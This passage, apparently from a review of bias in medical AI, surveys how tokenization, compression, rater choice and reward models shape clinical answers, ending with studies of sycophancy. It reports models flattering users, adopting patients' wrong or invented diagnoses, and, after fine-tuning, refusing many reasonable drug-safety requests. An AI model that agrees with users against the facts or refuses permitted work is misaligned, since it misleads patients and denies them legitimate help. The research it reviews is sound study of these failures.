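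Nayeem and Rafiei then paired whole names with split names from the same ethnic group and gender, and of similar frequency and length. They put the names into prompts about a patient and measured, partway through the network, how strongly three models favoured words such as "worried" and "ill" over words such as "healthy". On average, the models put about two percentage points more probability on the worried words when the name was whole, but by the final layer the difference had reversed. The models may also have seen the whole names more often in training, so the result doesn't establish that splitting a name changes a patient's care.

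Tokenizers also split some dialects into more tokens than others. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) found that text in African American English needs an average of 0.07 more tokens per word than text in standard American English. The gap is small but appeared with every tokenizer tested, including those of GPT-5 and Llama-3. Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer tokens than the standard.

In the opioid experiment, prompts stated the patient's group directly rather than implying it through names or dialect. However, the published example for Pacific Islanders misspells the group as "pasific islander", which a tokenizer would probably break into unusual pieces. If the test prompts contained the same error, the scores for that group partly measure the response to a typo.

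The nine models were also tiny by current standards, and this shows in their writing. In one published sample, Llama-3 trained on SlimPajama continued a case of chest pain with a prescription for a heart-lung transplant. Maslenkova and colleagues expect some of the sensitivity to patients' groups to fade in larger models. They may be right, but there is little evidence that size alone reduces bias. *Your fairness may vary* found only a low correlation between model size and fairness, and in *Cross-Care*, larger models were no closer to real disease rates than smaller ones.

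Ghate, Slaughter and Wilson (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, compared 131 models that match images with text, covering 26 datasets and 55 architectures. They also found that the pretraining data predicted how biased a model was. Datasets that developers had filtered with sophisticated methods to improve performance tended to produce more biased models. The effect of filtering is less consistent in language models. Yahia and colleagues found that keeping only the top-rated 10% of documents raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 for another.

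### Bias after compression

Compressing a model after training can also change its biases. The most common method is quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits, usually 8 or 4 instead of 16. A hospital that wants to run a model on its own computers to keep patients' data on site may have to use a quantized version.

*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models with 50 quantized versions of them on 13 bias tests. The overall scores often stayed the same while many individual answers changed. On one test, 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased, and the switches in each direction roughly cancelled out overall, but not for every group. Within a single model, bias became up to 18.6% worse for some groups and 14.1% better for others. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

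Most changes occurred where the model was already uncertain. Answers with high uncertainty changed 10–20% of the time on most tests, while confident answers changed less than 2% of the time. When Hua and colleagues made a model less certain before quantizing it, more of its answers changed. The 4-bit versions changed four to six times as many answers as the 8-bit versions. Rounding the parameters seems to act like a small random disturbance that can shift close decisions in either direction.

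Stronger compression can also increase bias. In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) found that quantization tended to slightly increase stereotyping and unfairness in generated text. The worst case was a version of Llama 3.1 with 3 bits per parameter. On questions that did not contain enough information to answer, its score for choosing the stereotyped answer rose from 3.8 to 13.0 out of 100. Its accuracy on a general knowledge test also fell from 63% to 43%, so a developer would probably have rejected it anyway. Qwen2.5's bias score stayed at 2.2 under the same compression.

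Pruning, which removes parameters altogether, may be riskier than quantization. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) cites two direct comparisons that found it worse, one for protected groups and one for trustworthiness in general. None of these studies used clinical cases, but their results mean that a compressed model needs its own bias test before it is used with patients, even if the original model has been tested.

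## What human raters prefer and what reward models learn from them

The nine models in the painkiller experiment had learned only to predict text. Nearly every model that doctors and patients use has also gone through post-training, in which developers use people's judgments of its answers to change how it behaves. This can introduce bias in three ways. First, the raters may come from a narrow group, so the model learns that group's tastes. Second, raters of all backgrounds may make the same mistakes. Third, the reward model, which predicts the raters' judgments, may exaggerate their preferences or reward things they didn't care about.

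### How comparisons become training

The developer fits the reward model, which scores each answer, to the raters' choices using this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β × (reward of A − reward of B))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), turns any number z into a probability. The constant β describes how consistently raters choose the answer with the higher reward. If answer A has a reward of 2 and answer B has a reward of 1, the formula predicts that a rater will choose A 73% of the time when β is 1, 95% when β is 3, and 50% when β is 0. Developers usually set β to 1 for every comparison.

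Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average of −log P, where P is the probability the formula assigned to the rater's actual choice. Pretraining uses the same kind of penalty, but for tokens instead of choices.

The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that maximise the average of:

reward − λ × log(new probability of the answer / old probability of the answer)

The old probability is the one the model gave the answer before this stage began. The second term is a penalty for moving away from that starting point. Without it, the model could drift towards strange answers that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. (OpenAI's papers also call this weight β, but it has nothing to do with the β in the first formula.)

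Disagreement among raters can disappear in this process. Suppose 100 raters compare two answers to a patient who has just learned that she has diabetes. Seventy prefer answer A, a detailed explanation, and 30 prefer answer B, three short sentences about what to do this week. With β at 1, the reward model fits this split best when A's reward is higher than B's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so at this stage the rewards still reflect the disagreement correctly.

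But the language model now gets a higher reward for A every time. If it was equally likely to give either answer before training, the training objective is highest when A is e^(0.85/λ) times as likely as B. With λ at 1, this would reproduce the 70–30 split. With λ at 0.1, A would be nearly 5,000 times as likely. OpenAI used 0.02 for one of its early models, which puts the ratio above 10^18. Real training stops well short of that ratio, but it pushes in the same direction, and the model almost never gives the short answer.

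The formula also treats all 30 choices of B the same, whether the people who made them were careless or find long texts hard to read. If most of them left school early, a large group of patients will get answers that suit somebody else. Keeping the 70–30 mix would not solve this, because the model would give short answers at random instead of to the people who want them. A reward model can learn to prefer B for some patients only if the prompt shows who is asking and the preference data contain enough such cases.

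### Who the raters are

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's early raters in unusual detail. The company hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the data company Scale AI to work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It chose people who were good at spotting sensitive content and whose rankings matched those of its own researchers. Of the 19 who answered an anonymous survey, 10 described themselves as Southeast Asian, six as White and two as Black. About three-quarters of the respondents were under 35 and none were 65 or older, although older people need the most medical care. Nearly 90% had a degree.

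OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other on the better answer 72.6% of the time. A second group, whose ratings OpenAI did not use for training, agreed 77.3% of the time. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so it usually couldn't tell whether other contractors would have disagreed.

The contractors' ratings also reflected OpenAI's instructions. During training, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluation it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. It also asked them to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and suspected that this was why InstructGPT sometimes hedged when the answer was obvious. A bias that seems to come from the raters may therefore come from the developer's guidelines.

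Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) later tested how much the choice of raters matters. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, they recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Each participant wrote their own prompts, received answers from up to four of 21 models, and rated them on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect". The models' ranking varied with where participants lived. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among US participants, a small Llama model was seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model was seven places higher in Africa. Some of this variation is chance, since random samples of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings.

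Kirk and colleagues then simulated what happens when a small group chooses one model for everybody. They drew 100 participants at random, found the model this group rated highest, and measured how well other people liked it. In the US data, non-White participants liked the chosen model less when all 100 raters were White than when the raters were a representative sample. Average satisfaction across the whole population was higher with the White raters, so a developer looking only at that average would have missed the problem. No model was the favourite of a majority. The most popular one won 45% of the time against three others, compared with 25% expected by chance.

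These results probably overstate the effect for medicine, because the project encouraged people to discuss their values and controversial subjects, where they disagree more than they would about a drug dose. But the results may also understate how much patients differ worldwide, because all the participants spoke English and the sample still had too many White, Western and educated people.

One possible response is to fine-tune models for individual users instead of looking for a single ranking, as the follow-up *PRISM-X* (2026) does with the same data. This could work well for the length and tone of an answer. It is riskier for the content, because a patient who likes being told that antibiotics will cure a cold would be told so more often.

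### Reward models and African American English

Most developers publish little about their raters, so researchers often have to examine the reward models instead. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested how 17 reward models handle African American English. They used 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a standard test that pairs each prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer. They translated the prompts and answers into the dialect using grammar and spelling rules that speakers had checked.

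All 17 reward models picked the preferred answer less often in African American English than in standard American English. Accuracy fell by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. The models also gave higher scores to the standard English version of an answer, even when the prompt was in African American English.

One prompt asked for help interpreting blood test results. When the answers were in standard English, a reward model preferred the one that warned that the assistant could not give reliable medical information and suggested a professional. When they were in African American English, it preferred the one that cheerfully offered to review the results. A patient might well want that help, but the reward model's preference shouldn't depend on dialect.

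The translations are the study's main weakness. Readers rated text translated with the spelling rules only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness on average, so the reward models may have reacted partly to odd writing. Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 pairs of texts written by people. Six reward models favoured standard English in these pairs, nine favoured African American English, and two showed no clear preference. But the texts were mostly social media posts without a prompt, which reward models don't usually score. The pairs also had no preferred and rejected answers, so they couldn't show whether the loss of accuracy occurs with natural writing.

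It also isn't clear that a reward for replying in standard English is harmful. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English found a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy than one that did not. The reward models' lower accuracy matters more for patients, because a language model trained with them would get less reliable feedback about how to answer people who write in dialect.

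Mire and colleagues found little African American English in the preference datasets and suggest that this partly explains the drop. They did not compare reward models trained on the choices of different raters, so the experiment can't show whether the raters' race or dialect made a difference.

### Mistakes that raters share

A more varied group of raters helps when people disagree because they want different things, but not when nearly everyone makes the same mistake. High agreement may even make the mistake look like a reliable answer.

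*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of anchoring, the tendency to cling to a first impression. A doctor who sees asthma in a patient's record may discount later signs of heart failure. If raters do the same, they will prefer the asthma diagnosis, and the reward model will learn to score it higher.

Their remedy is to give each comparison its own β. A second language model, acting as a judge, reads the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. Then:

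β = sigmoid(k × (θ − D))

Here θ is the threshold at which a choice starts to lose much of its weight, and k sets how abruptly that happens. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, a choice that the judge rates 80% likely to be biased gets a β of about 0.05, and one rated 20% likely gets about 0.95.

A low β reduces how far a comparison can move the rewards. Suppose three raters choose a biased answer and one chooses the correct answer. With β fixed at 1, the best fit gives the biased answer a reward 1.1 higher. If the judge rates the correct choice as more reliable, so that β is 0.95 for that choice and 0.05 for each of the other three, the best fit gives the correct answer a reward about 2.5 higher. Lowering β equally for all four choices would not change which answer gets the higher reward, because the reward model would widen the gap between the rewards to compensate.

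Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to trigger cognitive biases. They paired each correct answer with the answer that a biased person would give, and labelled the biased one as preferred in three-quarters of the comparisons. They then trained a small Mistral model on these labels. Its accuracy on 2,900 test questions was:

- 42.4% before the training
- about 1.7% after training with a fixed β
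- 67.6% after training with a variable β

The result for fixed β also shows how training amplifies the majority preference among labels. A quarter of the labels favoured the correct answer, but the trained model almost never gave it.

The method's gains depended on how well its judge could identify biased answers. For 21 types of bias, the judge identified the biased answer more than 85% of the time, and accuracy was more than 80 points higher than with a fixed β. For four other types, the judge did little better than guessing, and the gain was at most one point. On a smaller set of questions, the method beat fixed β by a wide margin, but its 8.3-point lead over the untrained model was not statistically significant because there were only 21 test questions.

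This experiment also differs greatly from medical feedback. The biased labels were simulated, not collected from human raters, and every question had a known answer. If raters were comparing two ways of explaining diabetes, a judge could easily mistake an unusual preference for an irrational one and give it less weight, which would make the problem of the 30 raters worse. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism. They also left out questions about stereotyping, so their results don't show whether a variable β would reduce bias against groups of patients.

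### What the reward model adds

A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, and it can learn to reward a feature that often accompanies good answers but doesn't make them good. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem with five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

Good answers differ from bad ones in many ways at once, so the team had to isolate each feature. For each feature, it took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each one, adding more of that feature and as little else as possible. To add jargon, for example, GPT-4o might turn "exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure" into a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis". GPT-4o then rewrote the result to remove the feature, and the team compared the two rewrites, so that any quirks of GPT-4o's style would appear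 in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote determined which answer humans preferred.

The team ran the pairs through four open reward models and three commercial language models that developers use as judges. On average, their choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time, which is worse than chance. They matched human preferences much more often on lists, which people also liked.

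Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 comparisons from the data that all four reward models had learned from. When only one of the two answers contained a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A reward model can lower its penalty by learning these patterns, even if raters chose the answers for other reasons. For example, raters may choose an expert's answer because it is more accurate, and that answer may also use more technical terms.

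The team then measured how strongly each feature correlated with preferences on the rewritten pairs. A correlation of +1 would mean that the answer with more of the feature always won, and −1 that it always lost. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people, so the reward model clearly tended to score answers with more of these features higher, while people slightly disliked the features when nothing else about the answer improved.

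The reward models strongly preferred jargon, although the imbalance in their training data was small (54.4%). This makes amplification plausible, but the imbalance may not have caused the preference. The people who judged the rewritten pairs were not the ones who rated the training data, so some of the gap may reflect a difference between the two groups.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the reward models by training them further on new comparisons. Each comparison ranked a good answer above a worse one that GPT-4o had rewritten to add one of the features. The table shows how this training changed the reward models' disagreement with people.

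| Feature | Change in disagreement with human majority (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

The correction made the reward models' treatment of lists and flattery worse because the models had not been overvaluing either. Before the correction, they rewarded lists about as much as people did, and flattery somewhat less. A developer who penalises every suspicious feature can therefore create a new bias in the opposite direction.

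This has already happened with length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one at the top of a leading benchmark. Each model chose between a wrong answer to a maths problem and a correct answer of either about 170 or about 480 words. The oldest model was more likely to choose the correct answer when it was long, but several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, were less likely to.

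All five reward models penalised uncertainty. Their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When both answers were wrong, they scored the one that sounded certain higher. The tests covered maths and general knowledge, but the same bias would be dangerous in medicine, where a doctor needs to know when a suggested diagnosis is only a guess. InstructGPT hedged too much after OpenAI told its raters to reward humility, so neither fault is an inevitable result of human feedback.

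The same reward models also favoured answers in certain positions in a list, and weakly favoured the writing style of particular language models. They often favoured answers that agreed with users who were wrong, a problem important enough in medicine to discuss separately.

Fein and colleagues found that they could reduce some of these biases without retraining. They recorded the numbers inside the reward model for answers with and without a feature such as hedging, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction p. For any new answer with internal numbers h, they removed the part that lay along that direction:

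corrected h = h − (p · h) × p

The corrections reduced the reward models' biases about length, uncertainty and, in most cases, position. Average accuracy on a general test was 70.1% before the corrections and 69.3% with all three. The method did not work for agreement with the user, because the reward models also became less likely to agree with users who were right. Useful and harmful agreement seem to share much of their internal representation.

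None of these tests compared groups of patients, but a preference for one kind of answer can still affect groups unequally. Jargon that is a nuisance to a nurse may be incomprehensible to a patient who reads poorly, so a reward model that scores jargon higher will do more harm to patients with less education.

### Physicians as raters

Ordinary raters can judge whether an answer is clear, but often not whether it is safe, so developers also recruit physicians. The best-known public example is HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors helped create its 5,000 conversations, which cover 26 specialties and 49 languages. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that these doctors have practised in 60 countries and that the test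 has 48,562 criteria.

The physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, listing what a good answer should include or avoid. Each criterion carries points, and GPT-4.1 checks whether an answer meets it. HealthBench is a test, but its rubrics can influence training much as preference data does. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring version of a model, or uses the score as a reward, adopts those physicians' idea of a good answer.

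OpenAI also had physicians grade a set of answers to check GPT-4.1's grading. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed these 60,896 judgments, which came from 186 of the 262 physicians. In most cases, two physicians had judged whether the same answer met the same criterion, and they disagreed 22.5% of the time. Physicians passed answers 77% of the time, so two who passed that share at random would disagree about 35% of the time. The actual rate is lower, but still high for people in the same profession applying the same written criterion.

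Physicians' disagreement was highest, at 30%, on whether the model had asked for missing information it needed. It was 25.8% for emergency referrals and 19.2% for hedging. Physicians mostly agreed about very good answers and split over borderline ones. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the conversation left out relevant facts or used ambiguous wording, but no higher when the medical evidence was uncertain. Clearer test cases might therefore reduce disagreement, although missing information accounted for only about 3% of the variation.

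Borgohain and Mariathas also calculated that only 2.4% of the variation in grades came from some physicians being stricter than others. This figure measures only overall strictness, so it does not show that it hardly matters which physicians a developer hires. Suppose US physicians pass every answer that recommends a scan and fail every answer that recommends waiting, while British physicians do the reverse. If the test contains equal numbers of both kinds of answer, everyone passes half of them, and strictness explains none of the variation. The variation would all be part of the 81.8% that Borgohain and Mariathas could not attribute to either the physician or the criterion.

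The analysis could not include the physicians' countries, race or sex because OpenAI had made the records anonymous. Neither this analysis nor the other studies described here link the identity of raters to bias against a group of patients in a medical model. To look for a link, researchers could have two groups of physicians compare the same answers, train one copy of a model on each group's choices, and run the same counterfactual tests on both copies.

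The automated grader, GPT-4.1, can't show whose judgment is right either, because it matches the physicians fairly well, including any preferences they share. Its agreement with them was 0.709 on a scale where 1 is perfect, about as good as the physicians' agreement with one another. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on 3,000 cases and got 0.707.

### Rubrics outside the health systems they describe

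There is better evidence that HealthBench favours some health systems over others. *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025) checked its 5,000 conversations against medical practice in Japan and found that some would need changes for use there. Some concerned diseases that are rare in Japan, such as cystic fibrosis. Some of the criteria were also unsuitable. For a user with suicidal thoughts, a criterion might require the number of a US or Russian hotline, so a model that gave a Japanese number would lose points even though that number would be more useful in Japan. Other advice also suited Japan, such as sending people to a travel clinic for vaccinations before a trip.

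*Beyond the Rubric* (2025) describes the same problem with Myna Bolo, an Indian chatbot for questions about sexual and reproductive health. Some of its answers lost points for citing Indian law or prices, because HealthBench's criteria were based on US legal protections and costs in dollars. The paper concludes that HealthBench has a Western bias. These grading mistakes are hard to defend, but the paper uses selected cases, so it doesn't show how often they happen.

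The Indian study also found a difference in style. In the team's user research, people, many of whom had limited literacy, wanted brief next steps and warning signs, especially when time was short, as with emergency contraception. HealthBench's criteria tended to reward more detailed guidance. This is similar to the diabetes example, except that here it was patients who wanted the short answer, and they had no say in the criteria.

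Length alone can also affect scores. HealthBench Professional, a later version with 525 cases based on clinicians' questions, adjusts its scores for answer length, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). This should discourage padding, but it doesn't determine how much detail a particular patient needs.

Some teams have responded by building local tests. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) is a version of HealthBench for Japan that clinicians there have reviewed. *ClinConsensus* (2026) is a test of 2,500 cases based on Chinese clinical practice. Local tests avoid penalising a model for giving the correct hotline number for that country, but a developer who sells one model across countries still has to decide which test to optimise for.

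Most of the criteria have support beyond the physicians' personal opinions. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers evaluate medical AI, compared 985 clinical criteria from HealthBench Professional with medical guidelines, using a language model and manual checks. The guidelines supported 881 of them and contradicted 28. Most of the rest concerned points that the guidelines did not mention. This is reassuring about the individual criteria, but the guidelines don't specify how many points each one should be worth. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because its physicians gave no explicit reason for weighting one element above another. Two rubrics with the same sound criteria but different weights could rank the detailed answer and the short one in opposite orders.

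## Agreement with the user in answers to medical questions

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. Researchers have documented unusually well how human feedback causes sycophancy, but feedback is not its only source.

### How approval can reward agreement

Suppose a patient tells a chatbot that he needs antibiotics for a cold. One answer explains that antibiotics don't work against colds, and another agrees and suggests how to ask a doctor for them. A rater without medical knowledge has to judge the answers by how they read, and may find the agreeable one kinder and more helpful. If the rater is the patient himself, that answer also confirms what he already believed. A reward model trained on such ratings then scores agreement higher, and the language model learns to agree more often.

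This can happen even if raters usually prefer the truth. Suppose the user is right in 800 of 1,000 comparisons, and raters choose the agreeable answer in 80% of those. In the other 200, the user is wrong, and raters choose the correction 70% of the time. Raters still choose the agreeable answer in 700 of the 1,000 comparisons. A reward model that can detect agreement but not whether the user is right will learn to reward agreement in general.

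In an early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found that all five tended to agree with users. When a user questioned an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

The team then looked for a cause in 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train its models. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model used the labels to predict the raters' choices. Whether an answer agreed with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. Raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points.

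Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception higher than a short correction 95% of the time. The short corrections gave no explanation, so the higher scores may partly reflect the extra detail in the persuasive answers. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still favored the false answer 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

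During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly tailored its feedback to users' opinions and repeated their mistakes. But when researchers generated up to 32 answers from another model and kept the one with the highest reward, some kinds of sycophancy became less common.

A later analysis suggests that human raters' preference for agreement is weak and depends on how developers collect the data. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded answers from three preference datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. In Anthropic's data, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries. The gap was often largest when the user was right.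 But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters still favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured disagreement.

Language models used as judges may favour agreement more than people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the commercial models they tested chose the more flattering of two answers about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Grading instructions can also encourage agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write instructions that rewarded values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. For "social harmony", the model wrote a rule to avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong.

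The team trained copies of a small Llama model with instructions that emphasised or suppressed each of 20 values. Emphasising a value raised inappropriate agreement for all 20, but only from 36.9% to 39.9% on average. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and values chosen at random had no consistent effect.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT, then used by 500 million people a week, noticeably more sycophantic. The company explained what happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, in more detail, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

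OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no pre-release evaluation measured sycophancy, and the company released the update. The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the new training also rewarded.

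OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. On the night of 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. This is a particular problem in medicine, where a patient may rate an answer minutes after reading it, before finding out whether the advice was good.

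The episode is strong evidence that post-training can make a model much more sycophantic. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs-up signal caused this, because OpenAI changed several things at once and reported no test that removed only that signal.

### A false claim about identical drugs

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, tested whether models would write medical advice that contradicted facts they had learned. They chose 50 drugs with both a brand name and a generic name, such as Tylenol and acetaminophen. Earlier tests had shown that the models could match such names almost perfectly. The researchers then asked the models for a persuasive letter saying that the brand-name drug had new side effects and that people should take the generic instead, which makes no sense because both names refer to the same drug.

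GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote the letter for all 50 drugs. The smaller Llama 3 model wrote it for 47, and the larger one refused 21 times. The researchers then tested two additions to the prompt, one permitting the model to refuse and the other telling it to first recall how the two names were related. Permission alone raised refusals to 32 for GPT-4 and 31 for GPT-4o but made little difference to the Llama models. The recall instruction alone helped GPT-4 and the smaller Llama model most. The table shows the effect of using both.

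| Model | Refusals out of 50, plain request | Refusals out of 50, both hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 21 | 46 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | at least 33 |

With both hints, GPT-4 and GPT-4o also explained in all 47 refusals that the drugs were the same. The smaller Llama model refused 33 times without giving the reason, which would leave a confused patient no better informed. The recall hint is hard to use in practice because whoever writes the prompt has to know in advance which fact the user has wrong.

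Fine-tuning avoids that difficulty. Chen and colleagues collected 300 good responses from GPT models that had received both hints, then trained GPT-4o-mini and the smaller Llama model to respond the same way without the hints. On 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training examples, GPT-4o-mini's refusals rose from 12 to 100, and it gave the correct reason in 79. Llama's refusals rose from 30 to 99, with the correct reason in 70. Both models also improved on requests that wrongly treated, for example, a writer and the writer's pseudonym as different people.

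The training also led the models to refuse some reasonable requests. The team tried 20, including ten based on real drug safety recalls, and GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and Llama with 12. Chen and colleagues consider this a good balance because the models explained their refusals. I am less satisfied, since a hospital could hardly use a model that refuses a quarter or more of such requests, though 20 requests are too few for a precise rate. The models' scores on ten general and medical benchmarks barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem.

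The study attributes the compliance to training for helpfulness, but it tested finished models, so it could not isolate the effect of that training. The models may also have handled the request as a writing exercise, since the user asked for a letter and did not express a belief.

### Pushback against newer models

In more recent tests, a simulated patient argues with the model. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 diagnostic cases. After the model's first diagnosis, the patient insisted on a different one for three turns without adding symptoms or test results. This wrong diagnosis could be a plausible alternative, an unrelated disease, a problem in an unrelated organ or an invented disease such as "Avernex syndrome".

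On average, the models adopted the patient's wrong diagnosis 23.2% of the time, and 32.1% when it was plausible. The table shows four of the models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which were then the free versions of two popular assistants. MedGemma is a version of Gemma with extra medical training.

| Model | Changed its leading diagnosis when the patient's belief was plausible | Adopted an invented disease |
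|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5% | 2.8% |
| MedGemma 27B | 48.3% | 26.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.2% | 50.0% |

Many of the changes were to a third diagnosis that neither the model nor the patient had proposed. GPT-5.6 Luna adopted the patient's plausible belief in 15.7% of conversations but changed its diagnosis in 41.5%. When patients expressed doubt without naming a disease, the leading diagnosis changed in 65% of conversations. The models seem to treat an objection as a sign that their answer was wrong, even when it contains no medical information.

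Some of this is ordinary instability. When the patient asked a neutral follow-up question as a control, GPT-5.6 Luna still abandoned 19.5% of the diagnoses it had rated most confident, while most of the other models abandoned 11.4% or less. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the results may not apply to versions that reason before answering. But reasoning doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) found that reasoning models left 26–42% of false assumptions unchallenged in questions about health, science and general knowledge.

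Models agree with users more often when the pressure lasts longer. *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) tested 20 models in conversations where a patient pressed an unsafe belief for five turns. The models agreed with the belief in 5.9% of first answers, in 58.5% of answers after the patient appealed to personal experience, and in 75.7% after a final demand for agreement. Over all five turns, the agreement rate was 21.9% for GPT-5.4-Mini and 66.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An instruction to avoid sycophancy reduced average unsafe agreement from 58.0% to 43.9%.

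Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, found much lower rates than *MedPRESS* in 1.2 million trials with five open models. The models endorsed a false medical claim in 2.5% of cases when the user included it in the question, and in 7.0% when the user raised it after a correct answer. A model's rate of medical sycophancy depends on the test, which probably explains most of the difference between the two papers. Ping and colleagues challenged a factual answer once, while Joy and Farhan escalated the pressure and counted an answer as unsafe if it supported the patient's belief at all, even with warnings.

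Citing several invented sources in the opening question raised the rate from 2.0% to 3.1%, but citing them after the model had answered lowered it from 8.7% to 5.7%. The models' written reasoning included closer scrutiny of the sources when they were cited after the answer.

### Which users get more agreement

Researchers have measured several differences between users, mostly in how they present themselves:

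- **Claimed profession.** In the trials by Ping and colleagues, models gave way to 9.0% of challenges from self-described physicians, 8.2% from medical students, 5.8% from nurses and 5.1% from laypeople. A doctor who is wrong is therefore less likely to be corrected than a patient who is.
- **Medical history.** Manoranjan and colleagues found that models adopted the belief of 43.0% of patients who claimed to have a rare disease and said doctors had long dismissed them. For patients who cited websites, cited another AI system or feared a serious diagnosis, the average was between 12.6% and 21.9%.
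- **Openness to disagreement.** In a general test of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found inappropriate agreement in 34.2% of answers to users who seemed closed to disagreement, and in 14.0% of answers to those who seemed open to it.
- **Personal profiles.** In the same test, placing a short profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

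No published study seems to have tested whether medical sycophancy varies with a patient's education or dialect. In related work, *MedRoundsQA* (2026) found that models diagnosed simulated patients less accurately when the patients had less education or were less fluent. *MIRA* (2026) found that wording that suggested low health literacy led to accurate answers that left out important information. Either result could occur without any change in how often the model agrees with the user.

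### Agreement learned before human feedback

The main rival explanation is that models learn to agree from pretraining text. In ordinary writing, an expert's statement is usually followed by agreement, so a model that predicts text well should learn some deference. Sharma and colleagues themselves noted that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began.

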